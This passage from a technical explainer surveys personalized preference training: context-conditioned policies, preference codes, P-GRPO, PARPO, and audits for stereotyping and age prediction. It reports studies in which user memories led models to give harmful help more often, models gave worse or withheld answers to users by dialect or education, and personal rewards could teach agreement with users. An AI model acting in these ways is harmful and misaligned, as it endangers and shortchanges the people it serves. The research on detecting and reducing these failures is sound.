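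If one type of simulated rater fails, the developer can collect more human ratings for that type and use them to correct the simulated scores. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) proposes such a correction and collects more of the human annotations from the groups that models represent worst. It also warns that people in those groups do more of the work, and that any annotator who supplies demographic data could be identified from it.

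## Training a policy that takes user or group context

A steerable policy can give each rater type its own answer to the same prompt. If the user context identifies the type correctly, the conditioned objective splits into a separate problem for each type, and each has the same form of solution as ordinary RLHF:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x,z)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_z(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

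The type's share $p(z)$ has dropped out, so a large type has no more influence than a small one. Adding 10 to all of one type's rewards also changes nothing, so a developer doesn't have to decide what counts as equally bad for two people, as they would with max-min.

In the summary example with $\beta = 0.1$, the policy almost always writes long summaries for type A, short ones for B and medium ones for C. Its average reward is 3 points, compared with 4/3 for the best single policy. Correct context can't lower the best achievable average, because a policy can always ignore it, but it also can't help on prompts where every type has the same favourite answer.

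Real training falls short of this solution. One network has to serve every type, so learning one type's tastes can disturb what it has learned about another's. The developer also has to estimate each $r_z$ from that type's own choices. This requires knowing which comparisons came from the same person, which reduces privacy, and splitting the data by type leaves little for each reward function.

### Profiles in the prompt

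The simplest design puts a description of the user before the request in the policy's input. Each training step draws a user and a prompt, adds the user's profile, generates a group of answers and scores each one with the reward function for that user's type. GRPO then compares answers written for the same user. Under rater sampling, GRPO's division by the standard deviation let type C's mild preference win, but here it can't change which length scores best for a given type.

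The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) describes the same kind of policy for assistants that act on a user's behalf. The assistant uses an estimate of the user's preferences instead of a known type. It bases the estimate on past interactions, feedback and explicit statements, and updates it over time.

Much of a user's long history is irrelevant to any one request. *Optimizing User Profiles via Contextual Bandits for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Personalization* (2026) trains a separate policy to choose which of the user's records go into the prompt. The policy scores the records, the language model answers using the few that score highest, and the policy receives a higher reward when the answer is closer to a reference answer for that user.

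Users can read and correct a written profile. But the policy can also react to any detail in it, including ones unrelated to the request.

### A code learned from the user's choices

A developer can instead summarize a user's choices as a code, a short list of numbers. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) introduced an influential version. An encoder reads a few of the user's comparisons and produces a normal distribution over possible codes. The method draws a code $z$ from that distribution, and a reward model scores answers with $z$ as an extra input. Both networks train together to maximize

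$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z)-r(x,y_l,z)\big)\big]-\kappa\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid D)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the user's set of comparisons, $q$ is the encoder's distribution, $y_w$ is the answer the user chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. The first term rewards correct predictions of the user's choices. The second term pulls the codes towards a standard normal distribution, with strength $\kappa$, which discourages the encoder from memorizing individual users. The policy then trains with $z$ as its context and $r(x,y,z)$ as its reward. This method does not require rater types to be defined in advance.

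The 2024 paper also reports that the learned rewards can have a much wider range for some users than for others, which makes reinforcement learning across users harder. It keeps the rewards within bounds by deriving them from a pairwise classifier.

A more basic failure is posterior collapse, in which the encoder gives every user nearly the same code. The KL term falls to zero, the reward model stops using $z$, and the method becomes ordinary RLHF with one reward for everyone. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports this in a dataset with four types of simulated user, who choose answers by GPT-4's scores for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following or truthfulness. Variational preference learning collapsed with both language models and all three values of $\kappa$ that the researchers tried. They suggest that noisy comparisons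 make the codes unreliable, while the reward model can predict many choices from the prompt and answer alone.

Their repair starts from an imaginary opponent for each user, who makes the opposite choice in every comparison. When the encoder worked properly on a simple dataset, the opponent's average code was roughly the user's with the sign reversed, and the variance stayed the same. In a collapsed encoder, swapping the choices changed neither. The new method therefore adds a loss

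$$\tfrac12\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu')\big)+\tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell')\big)$$

where $\mu$ and $\ell$ are the mean and log-variance of the user's code, $\mu'$ and $\ell'$ are those of the opponent, and $\eta$ balances the two parts. The loss is zero only if the means point in opposite directions and the log-variances in the same one, so an encoder that ignores the choices can't satisfy it. In the summary example, reversing all of a type A user's choices gives type B's ranking, and the encoder has to place the two on opposite sides.

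Two further changes let the codes follow non-normal distributions and reduce a code's influence on the reward when evidence about the user is weak. The table gives the share of choices that each reward model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, predicted correctly.

| Reward model | Two user types | Four user types |
|---|---|---|
| One reward for everyone | 62.6% | 57.4% |
| Variational preference learning | 62.7% | 57.1% |
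| Swap-guided preference learning | 63.7% | 62.2% |

With four types, the repair adds about 5 points. With two types, the older method hadn't collapsed at this setting, and 91% of its code's dimensions varied between users. It still predicted choices no better than one shared reward, so a code can vary between users without being useful. The simulated users also chose strictly by fixed scores, whereas real people contradict themselves. The researchers acknowledge that users may find a set of separate comparisons burdensome and unnecessary.

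### Shared features with personal weights

Another design assumes that people care about the same features of an answer but weigh them differently. User $i$'s reward is

$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{k}\lambda_{i,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

where the features $\phi_k$ are shared and the weights $\lambda_{i,k}$ are personal. Two features suffice for the summary example. Let the first be −1 for short, 0 for medium and 1 for long, and let the second be 1 for medium and 0 otherwise. Weights of (2, −1) for type A, (−2, −1) for type B and (0, 1) for type C reproduce every reward gap. Once a model has learned the features, it needs only two numbers for a new user.

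The model has to learn the features from the users it trains on. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, works out how diverse those users must be. The weights must cover every direction in feature space along which an error could change someone's best answer. A simpler condition that guarantees this is that the matrix

$$G=\mathbb{E}_i\big[\lambda_i\lambda_i^{\top}\big]$$

has full rank, meaning that no combination of features leaves every user indifferent. With equal shares of the three types, $G$ is diagonal with entries 8/3 and 1, so the condition holds. If all the training users were type C, the first entry would be 0. Their choices would show whether people like medium summaries but nothing about short against long.

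Kang measures success by regret, the reward users lose when the model's top-ranked answer isn't their favourite. Under the diversity condition, a learner that refits its estimates after every choice and mostly gives the answers it currently rates highest has bounded total regret, however long it runs. Without the condition, total regret for a broad class of learners grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. The proofs assume a finite set of users, rewards of exactly the form above, and a clear margin between each user's best answer and the next. In a simulation built to satisfy the condition, with ten users and ten features, most of the regret came early in the 400,000 rounds.

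The lower bound is a concern mainly for new users. For the users who supplied the data, an error in the features that leaves all their choices unchanged also leaves their reward gaps unchanged, so it can't give any of them a worse answer. But a model trained only on type C users couldn't serve a type A user well, because no weights on its learned features would separate long summaries from short ones.

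A new user may also supply very few comparisons. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, train starting weights that a few examples can quickly adjust. In each round, the method adjusts these weights with one learning step on a tenth of a user's training comparisons and tests them on the rest. It then changes the starting weights and the shared features to improve the test results, with more emphasis on users whose choices it predicts badly.

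The researchers used human choices from PRISM, in which 1,287 people had about six conversations each, and from comparisons of Reddit summaries by 40 people. Half the people in each dataset appeared only at test time. The table gives prediction accuracy over all users, with up to 100 training comparisons per person in the Reddit data.

| Reward model | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One reward for everyone | 64.4% | 67.8% |
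| Variational preference learning | 64.3% | 67.6% |
| LoRe, an earlier method with personal weights | 63.0% | 68.3% |
| Trained starting weights, older base model | 64.9% | 68.8% |
| Trained starting weights, newer base model | 65.3% | 69.6% |

Most of the rival methods used the older base model, so the fairest estimate of the gain over one shared reward is about 0.5 points on PRISM and 1 point on Reddit. None of the earlier personalized methods beat the shared reward on PRISM. For the worst-served tenth of PRISM users, the new method was right only 38% of the time, which is below chance. That figure is low partly because each person had only a few test comparisons, so some people were bound to score badly by chance.

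Kang also describes the wider evidence as mixed, with some studies finding that a shared reward matches or beats personal ones. *FleetPilot* (2026) explains this by arguing that a few comparisons are compatible with many preferences, so a personal reward model may rely on accidental correlations. Such a model also goes out of date when tastes or tasks change. *FleetPilot* proposes leaving the language model's weights unchanged and adjusting its activations for each request, using the difference between its activations with relevant and irrelevant context about the user.

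### Normalizing rewards by each cluster's history

Even with good reward models, some users are easier to please than others. Wang and colleagues at Apple propose personalized GRPO (P-GRPO) for this situation. It divides users into clusters, which stand in for rater types, and keeps a running mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of all the rewards that each cluster $c$ has given so far. These replace the mean $\mu_G$ and standard deviation $\sigma_G$ of the answer group. The new advantage is related to the ordinary GRPO advantage $A_i$ by

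$$\frac{r_i-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}=\frac{\sigma_G}{\sigma_c}\,A_i+\frac{\mu_G-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

Suppose type A has so far received equal numbers of short, medium and long summaries, and their rewards have a mean of 1.67 and a standard deviation of 1.70. The policy then writes three long summaries and a medium one. Ordinary GRPO gives the long ones +0.58 each and the medium one −1.73. P-GRPO gives them +1.37 and −0.39, because long summaries score far above type A's average so far and medium ones only slightly below it. If all four were long, ordinary GRPO would give each zero, while P-GRPO would still give each +1.37.

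The second term on the right is the same for every answer in the group, so it doesn't change the expected direction of training, though it can add noise when some prompts are easier than others. The lasting change comes from the first term, where dividing by the cluster's standard deviation stops the algorithm from inflating trivial differences within a group and gives clusters that use wide and narrow ranges of scores more equal influence.

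Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary GRPO favours some clusters over others. In their example, answers either pass or fail, and a cluster with a 50% pass rate gets stronger updates than clusters with 10% or 90%. But by their formula, P-GRPO would produce the same imbalance if each answer group resembled its cluster's history. Any benefit of P-GRPO must therefore come from groups that differ from that history, so it depends on the data.

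Their main test used MovieLens-1M, a dataset of film ratings. The policy read a user's age bracket, gender, occupation and recent films, and had to pick which of four films the user watched next. The researchers grouped users into ten clusters by their demographic details. With Qwen3-8B, P-GRPO picked the right film 65.77% of the time and ordinary GRPO 63.79%, a gap of about 2 points. In a comparison with more methods, also on Qwen3-8B, both scored higher and the gap was nearly 4 points.

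| Method | Correct film | Gap between best and worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| GRPO with clusters normalized within each batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Variational preference learning | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

Only P-GRPO's gain over GRPO was statistically significant. Variational preference learning was almost as accurate on average, but its performance was much less even across clusters. With a single cluster, which keeps the running history but ignores differences between users, accuracy was 73.0%, so clustering accounts for most but not all of the gain in this comparison. With 50 clusters, accuracy fell to 74.1% and the gap between clusters rose to 26.9 points, probably because some clusters had too little data.

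The GRPO and P-GRPO policies both read the user's profile, so the experiment measures how much the different normalization helped but not how much the profile did. The same reward rule also applied to everyone (a point for the correct film plus a small bonus for the right format), so users differed in what they had watched but not in how they judged an answer.

In three text tasks, the policy wrote music reviews in the style of seven invented people, wrote book reviews, or described the next song a listener would play. The reward used ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases an output shares with a reference text. For Qwen3-8B, overlap in single words rose from 0.608 to 0.627 on music reviews, from 0.608 to 0.614 on book reviews and from 0.434 to 0.465 on song descriptions. GPT-OSS-120B, as a judge, preferred P-GRPO's book reviews 68% to 70% of the time, depending on the wording of its instructions,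 but preferred its song descriptions only 50% to 55% of the time.

Higher overlap shows that a policy's output has moved closer to a particular text, but not that a reader would like it better. The book task is the furthest from personalization because its clusters were star ratings. A policy can learn to write a harsher review when told to give two stars without learning anything about an individual's taste. The training did little damage to general knowledge. Qwen3-8B's score on the MMLU knowledge test moved by at most 0.06 points, and the smaller Gemma-2B's fell by up to 0.6.

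### Limiting what context can change

A personal reward covers everything that users of a given type like. If they like being agreed with or getting reckless advice, the policy learns to agree with them or give such advice. Developers can limit this by splitting the reward into a shared part, for qualities such as accuracy and safety, and a personal part, for matters of taste.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, do this with a method called PARPO, for assistants that plan and use tools. It computes a separate advantage for each part and adds them:

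$$A_i=w_{\text{base}}A_i^{\text{base}}+w_{\text{pers}}A_i^{\text{pers}}$$

The quality advantage $A_i^{\text{base}}$ is the ordinary GRPO one. For the personal advantage, PARPO keeps a running mean $m_u$ and variance $v_u$ of each user's rewards and compares every answer with the baseline

$$b=\max\big(\mu_G,\;m_u-\gamma\sqrt{v_u}\big)$$

before dividing by $\sqrt{v_u}$. The second entry sets a floor. Suppose a user's rewards have averaged 4 with a standard deviation of 1, and $\gamma = 1$. If four new answers score 1, 1, 2 and 2, the baseline is 3 instead of the group's mean of 1.5, and the personal part of the advantage discourages all four. Ordinary GRPO would encourage the two that scored 2, although both are poor by this user's standards.

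The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on ETAPP, a benchmark for personal assistants, and then removed parts of the method. The first two scores in the table are out of 5, and the overall score also includes how proactive the assistant was.

| Training | Personalization | Procedure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 4.23 | 3.84 | 0.771 |
| No quality reward | 3.77 | 3.67 | 0.720 |
| No personal reward | 3.75 | 3.73 | 0.721 |
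| Both rewards, no user history | 3.90 | 3.60 | 0.725 |

The two rewards don't work independently, since dropping the quality reward lowered the personalization score almost as much as dropping the personal reward did. In a blind study, 15 experts scored answers to 20 tasks and gave PARPO the highest average, ahead of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and another trained agent. Its largest lead was on relevance to the user. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this study is small.

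A weighted sum doesn't guarantee a minimum quality, because a large personal advantage can make up for a poor quality score. With both weights set to 1, an answer with a quality advantage of −1 and a personal advantage of +2 still gets +1, so training makes it more likely. For qualities that answers should have whatever the user prefers, a developer can use a shared check and reward every answer that fails it less than any answer that passes. The personal reward then only ranks the answers that pass.

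If the judge that applies the check doesn't see the user's profile, it can't pass an otherwise unacceptable answer because of who the user is. But it will miss dangers that only the profile reveals, such as a recipe with peanuts for someone allergic to them. One solution is to let the profile add reasons to reject an answer but never remove any.

### Harmless memories, harmful requests

Context about a user can make a model less safe even when the user isn't trying to manipulate it. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving assistants memories of ordinary conversations about hobbies, work and plans, then sending them harmful requests from existing safety tests. It used ten user histories to compare five memory systems with the same model without memory. A separate model judged whether each answer gave harmful help.

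| Model | Harmful answers without memory | With memory, across five systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

The average rate rose in every combination, by 15.8% to 243.7% relative to the model without memory. The researchers attribute this to intent legitimation, in which the model infers an innocent reason for a request from what it remembers about the user. In one of their examples, an assistant that remembers a user's hiking trips treats a dangerous request as a question about campfires.

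Adding memories of harmless conversations on one theme, such as money worries or illness, increased harmful answers mainly in the matching category of requests. Wording the requests as the user might put them increased harmful answers further, but only when the assistant had that user's memories. The largest increase was for a user who had lost people close to her and relied heavily on the assistant for emotional support. In Qwen3-8B, memories also moved the representations of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones.

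In a simple countermeasure, the assistant looked for memories that might make the request seem legitimate before answering, and added a reminder not to use personal information to justify unsafe help. For GPT-4o-mini with two of the memory systems, this cut harmful answers from about 28% to below 20%, which was lower than the rate without memory. With a third system, it cut them from 29.7% to 24.1%, but the assistant's score on ordinary questions about the user's past also fell from 30.0 to 24.4.

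These models are older than today's leading ones, and each harmful request was a single message. Guo and colleagues also added memories to finished models rather than training a policy on personal rewards. Such training might worsen the problem if it taught the policy to defer to context, or reduce it if it included harmful requests alongside harmless profiles and a shared safety check. Still, their results show that a model can pass a safety test with no context and fail it when given information about the user.

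### Testing a steerable policy

The basic test of a policy that takes context is to compare it with one trained on the same data, with the same algorithm, but without context. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) makes this comparison for one type of reward model, where one version receives a representation of the user and the other receives only the request and the answer. Comparing the policy with the model it started from would also attribute to the context any improvements that came from the rest of training. Real users should judge the answers to their own requests, and the developer should report the gain for each rater type as well as the average.

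To test the policy on new users, a developer has to keep some users' data out of training entirely. Holding out a few comparisons from every user only measures how well the policy serves users it was trained on. The developer should then give the policy increasing amounts of context from each new user, for example one, five and then twenty comparisons, to find how much it needs before it beats the version without context.

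Developers need to test the policy separately with wrong context, because they will sometimes infer a user's type incorrectly, and a good overall average can hide very poor results for those users. In the summary example, a policy that always follows its context averages 3 points when the context is right and a third of a point when it is wrong, assuming wrong context is equally likely to name either of the other two types. The policy beats the best single policy's average of 4/3 as long as the context is right more than 37.5% of the time, which is only slightly better than guessing among the three types. At 80% accuracy the overall average is 2.47, but the one user in five who gets the wrong context averages a quarter of what the best single policy would provide.

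The developer can test whether the policy uses the context by giving each user someone else's profile or code. If satisfaction doesn't fall, the policy is probably ignoring the context, as it would after posterior collapse. When Wang and colleagues randomized half of the users' cluster labels, accuracy fell from 75.7% to 74.3%, and it fell to 72.0% when they randomized all of them. That experiment didn't test whether the policy used the profiles, because the labels only determined which history was used to normalize the rewards, and the policy still read each user's real profile.

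Finally, the policy needs a neutral default for when it has no information about the user. Leaving the profile blank won't produce that default unless training included blank profiles, so a developer can remove the context from some training conversations and score those with a population aggregate. The choice of aggregate determines how the policy responds to users without a profile.

With shared features, the average of everyone's weights reproduces the mean reward exactly, because the reward is linear in the weights. Setting all the weights to zero makes the reward zero, so the policy stays at the starting model. With codes from an encoder, the average is not guaranteed to reproduce the mean reward, and an all-zero code may resemble one particular type. The developer should therefore compare the default's answers with those of a policy trained directly on the aggregate, and repeat the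 safety tests with blank, correct and swapped profiles.

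## Inferring who the user is, and testing for stereotyping

A steerable policy can get its user context from what users say, from their past choices, or from a guess about who they are. These sources differ in how much the developer has to assume about the user.

| Source of context | What the developer presumes | What it can justify | What it can't justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated preference, such as "keep it short" | The user meant it and still does | Following it on matters of taste | Wrong or unsafe answers |
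| Past choices | This request resembles earlier ones | Adjusting length, format or detail | Conclusions about the user's population group |
| A stated group, such as "I'm 70" | Membership matters for this request | Using facts that depend on it, such as drug risks at that age | Assuming tastes or abilities thought typical of the group |
| A group inferred from a name, dialect or topic | The guess is right and membership matters | A question, or a precaution the user can undo | Silently changing the advice or its quality |

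Each extra assumption about a user adds a chance of error. Suppose a model assigns people to a population group based on their dialect, and 80% of those assignments are correct. If 60% of the group's members and 20% of other people prefer short summaries, someone assigned to the group has a 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 52% chance of preferring them. Asking the person what length they prefer would settle the question. Sorensen and colleagues' results also support using direct evidence of preferences before demographics, since past ratings generally predicted people's judgements better than demographics did.

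Models often give a stated group more influence than the request warrants. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, asked seven models the same questions with six kinds of cue about the user's age, gender or race. They made 24 comparisons for each kind of cue, one per pairing of task and attribute. When the user stated the attribute, answers differed significantly between groups in 20 of the 24. Real chat histories produced differences in 9, and a name in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) in only 1. Users who stated an older age got salary recommendations up to $5,000 higher. Part of this may be what people want, because someone who mentions their age may expect the model to use it, whereas people don't expect their name to affect answers in this way.

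### What a guess is worth

In the summary example, a policy that trusts its guess averages 3 points when the guess is right and, if errors fall evenly on the other two types, a third of a point when it is wrong. With accuracy $a$, the average utility is

$$3a+\frac{1-a}{3}=\frac{8a+1}{3}$$

As with wrong context in general, a policy that acts on a guess about the user beats the best single policy when the guess's accuracy $a$ exceeds 0.375. The threshold is below 0.5 because a correct guess gains 1.67 points over the single policy, while a wrong guess loses 1 point.

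That average doesn't excuse the harm to the people the policy misclassifies. Type A and B users average 2 points under the single policy. When misclassified, they get 0 or 1 point, an average of 0.5, and other users' gains don't compensate them. A user's name and dialect also stay the same across conversations, so the policy may misclassify the same people every time. Suppose its accuracy is 92.5% for four fifths of users and 30% for the remaining fifth, who don't fit the stereotype, which makes 80% overall. The average across all users is 2.47 points. If both groups contain equal numbers of each type, the users who don't fit the stereotype average 1.13, less than they would get under the single policy.

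A policy does better if it considers how likely its guess is to be wrong and how much a mistake would lower the score. At 40% accuracy, a user who looks like type C has a 30% chance of being type A and a 30% chance of being type B. A medium summary earns this user's expected 1 point, while a short one earns 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 on average, so the policy should ignore the guess and write a short summary. This raises its overall average from 1.40 to 1.47 points and makes any accuracy above a third useful.

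Above 50% accuracy, the two policies behave identically in this example because the worst outcome is only 0. If an unwanted long summary instead scored −12, they could differ. For a user who is 80% likely to be type A, a long summary would have an expected score of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 12 = 0.8, while a medium one would score 1 for either type. A policy that acts only on its best guess would still write the long one. The policy could also ask the user. In the original example at 80% accuracy, a question that settles the type raises the average score from 2.47 to 3, so asking is worthwhile if the annoyance lowers the user's score by less than about half a point.

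Guesses about which population groups a user belongs to are often poor. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) gave Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, single conversations from PRISM and asked it to describe the user. The scores are micro-averaged F1, which equals the share of correct guesses when every user has exactly one label.

| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Always guessing the largest group |
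|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4% | 58.9% |
| Gender | 58.6% | 49.8% |
| Age | 50.5% | 52.8% |
| Ethnicity | 68.4% | 73.2% |
| Education | 33.0% | 59.7% |

Most of these scores exceed 37.5%, but that threshold applies to three equally common types. When one group is much larger than the others, a model can guess that group every time and be right most of the time without using any information about the individual. The researchers turned off Kimi's reasoning mode and showed it one conversation per guess, so a newer model with years of stored chats might do much better.

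### Stereotypical cues in controlled conversations

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, built 14,000 conversations from templates to test how stereotypes influence a model. A simulated user introduces themselves, with or without stating their age, gender, race or socio-economic status, and then asks for advice in six more rounds. The requests mention either neutral things, such as bread, or foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits that stereotypes link to a group. The study covered 13 groups and three open-weight models.

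The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect which user group a model's internal activations indicated. They also asked the models about the user's identity, either directly ("What is my race?") or indirectly, through requests whose answers depend on it.

Stereotypical content had a strong effect when the user had stated no identity. After conversations about stereotypically Asian items, the probe for Gemma 2 9B labelled the user Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from 0% to 24.6%. Yet no model named the stereotyped group in more than 2% of its answers to direct questions, so an auditor who only asked the models about the user would have missed the effect. It did show up in responses to indirect requests, such as when the user asked for a story about a festival from their own culture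 and Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

Stating an identity reduced the effect but didn't always remove it. When users who had introduced themselves as white or non-binary discussed things linked to another group, Gemma's probe predicted the stereotyped group 56% to 74% of the time and the stated group 24% to 39%. Llama's probe predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Gender stereotypes that clashed with the stated identity also led Gemma to mention the stereotyped gender in an additional 8% to 26% of its answers to indirect requests.

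As a remedy, the researchers added a multiple of the probe's weights for the stated group to the model's activations. The stated group then became the model's most likely description of the user in more than 77% of conversations. For users who hadn't stated a group, the researchers steered towards a "no information" label. This mostly failed to make the model neutral, and its answers to indirect requests mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

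Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, measured how identity cues change film recommendations. They generated 50 sets of matched conversations in which each user message contained either an identity cue, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, or neutral filler. Every conversation ended with the same request for five films. Cues linked to Black users and to children significantly changed the recommendations of all five models. Cues linked to white users did not significantly change any model's recommendations, perhaps because the models' default recommendations already resemble what they would give a white user.

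Instructing the models to ignore demographics had little effect, and on Mistral-7B it sometimes moved the recommendations closer to the cue. Yan and colleagues had more success removing the direction in which the cue had shifted the model's activations. On Qwen3-8B, this method was up to nine times as effective as the instruction, and even the strongest version lowered the score on the MMLU knowledge test by at most 2.8 points. Removing one cue's influence without disturbing another's was harder. In 18 tests on conversations with two kinds of cue, the targeted content fell significantly in seven, and the other kind stayed unchanged in only three of those seven. The researchers also warn that removing the age signal could deprive children of suitable recommendations.

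### Real conversations and the role of topic

Both experiments pack cues into nearly every message, but the cues in real conversations are weaker and more mixed. To study real chats, Neplenbroek and colleagues placed conversations from PRISM and a second dataset before questions about salaries, government benefits, medicine, law and politics. Where salary recommendations differed significantly between population groups, the gap between the highest and lowest groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. On yes-or-no questions, the largest gap between groups was 4.9 percentage points. Answers varied much more between individual conversations, by up to $20,000 on salaries and 50 percentage points on yes-or-no questions.

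The topic of the earlier conversation was usually the best predictor of the advice. Models recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about job searches or tight budgets. Younger people discuss job searches more often, which helps explain why they get slightly lower recommendations. This can happen without the model inferring anyone's age. Controlling for topic reduced the influence of population group by about 15%, so topic accounts for only part of the group differences. Telling the models not to use the user's characteristics helped only with political questions.

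Dialect can change answers in a similar way. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) gave 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2, signalling race through names, chat histories, explicit labels or African American English. When asked for the user's race, OLMo never answered "Black" on the basis of dialect, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed the advice of the other two models. Stopping a model from inferring race would therefore not be enough to remove this disparity.

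### Answer quality by dialect and education

Results on factual accuracy are more worrying than those on film recommendations, because a user's dialect should not change whether an answer is correct. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) rewrote test questions in the grammar of several varieties of English. It kept only questions that a model had answered correctly in standard American English, so scores could only fall. In Chicano English, three models got between 4.8% and 10.7% of these MMLU questions wrong, and less than 1% of those from SciQ, a science test. Part of the loss may come from rewording in general. Rewording the questions within standard English as well would separate that effect from the effect of dialect.

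*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) reports that models gave less accurate answers and simpler explanations when prompts were in African American English rather than standard English. Explanations for standard English prompts tended to require a college reading level, while those for African American English prompts more often suited a reader at the end of high school or below. The lower accuracy benefits nobody, though some readers may prefer the simpler explanations.

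Descriptions of the user can have similar effects. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found the largest drops in performance for non-native English speakers with less formal education. The difference was much smaller for more educated users from outside the United States. Claude also withheld information more often from less educated users. The models in that study are several generations old, but newer studies also find gaps. In some tests by Weeber and colleagues, models' accuracy in judging medical claims and moral disputes was more than 5 points lower for non-binary users than for men.

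### Age prediction in ChatGPT

ChatGPT openly infers whether its users are under 18 and changes the service accordingly. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model whose inputs include the age of the account, usage patterns, times of activity and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics the user discusses. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users whom the system judges to be under 18 automatically get a version with stricter content limits and more step-by-step help with homework.

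The prediction can override a stated date of birth. The argument for this is that children have a reason to lie about their age, and that treating a child as an adult is worse than treating an adult as a child. When the system is unsure, OpenAI applies the protections. If the first mistake is nine times as bad as the second, applying them is the right choice whenever the chance that the user is a child exceeds 1/(1 + 9) = 10%. But about nine in ten users just above that threshold would be adults.

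Little is publicly known about the system's errors. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the system at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. The article puts the number of underage users at about 100 million a week, so a 12% error rate would affect about 12 million. OpenAI's announcements and help page give no error rate in either direction. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the system has put some adults in teen mode, but not how many. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, note that outsiders don't know how well the system detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age.

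Adults can appeal through Persona, an identity-verification company, with a live selfie or a government ID, and in Italy they may need both. Persona deletes the images within seven days and doesn't pass them to OpenAI. Users can also object by email. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once a check succeeds, so the main way to avoid the prediction is to provide stronger evidence of age. Some of the adults in TechRadar's report see this as an invasion of privacy. Still, the system notifies users when an updated prediction moves them to the teen version, shows the category in their settings and lets them contest it. Users get no such notice, setting or appeal when an unstated cue changes their film recommendations or salary advice.

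Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* describes YouTube's system as the same kind of model as OpenAI's. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) reports that YouTube's system has wrongly restricted many adults' accounts. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reports that Character.AI introduced age checks while barring under-18s from open-ended chats. An adult misjudged as a minor there could lose the product's main function.

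### A counterfactual audit

To test a policy for stereotyping, an auditor sends it the same request several times and changes only the cue about who the user is. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), an OpenAI study, did this by varying the name in a chatbot's stored information about the user. The study acknowledges that this method misses differences in how population groups write and what they write about.

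The choice of cue can even reverse the result. Tonneau and colleagues tested three models on three kinds of advice. In eight of the nine combinations of model and advice, at least two cues gave opposite results for which race got the better outcome, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. The direction found in a single-cue audit would have differed from that found with the majority of cues in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. An auditor should therefore test names, dialects, real chat histories and stated labels separately, and report each result instead of a pooled average.

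Dialects are hard to isolate because a rewrite also changes formality and reading level. The auditor needs a control version that changes as much of the wording but stays within the standard variety. For chat histories, the control is a conversation on the same topic. Models also answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. If $d$ measures how much two answers differ, the effect beyond this ordinary variation is

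$$\mathbb{E}\big[d(y_{\text{cue}},\,y_{\text{neutral}})\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[d(y_{\text{neutral}},\,y'_{\text{neutral}})\big]$$

where $y_{\text{neutral}}$ and $y'_{\text{neutral}}$ are two separate answers to the prompt without the cue.

The auditor should measure content, tone and quality separately. For content, Yan and colleagues measured the share of recommended films that fit a stereotype and subtracted the share for the neutral conversation. If two films in five fit the stereotype when the cue is present and one in five does when it's absent, the shift is 0.2. Tone includes reading level, warmth and hedging. Quality means whether the answer is correct and complete. Whoever scores quality shouldn't see the cue, because a model acting as judge can caricature the user just as a simulated rater can. People should also check a sample of the scores. In the film study, a human annotator agreed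 with GPT-4o's labels 80% of the time.

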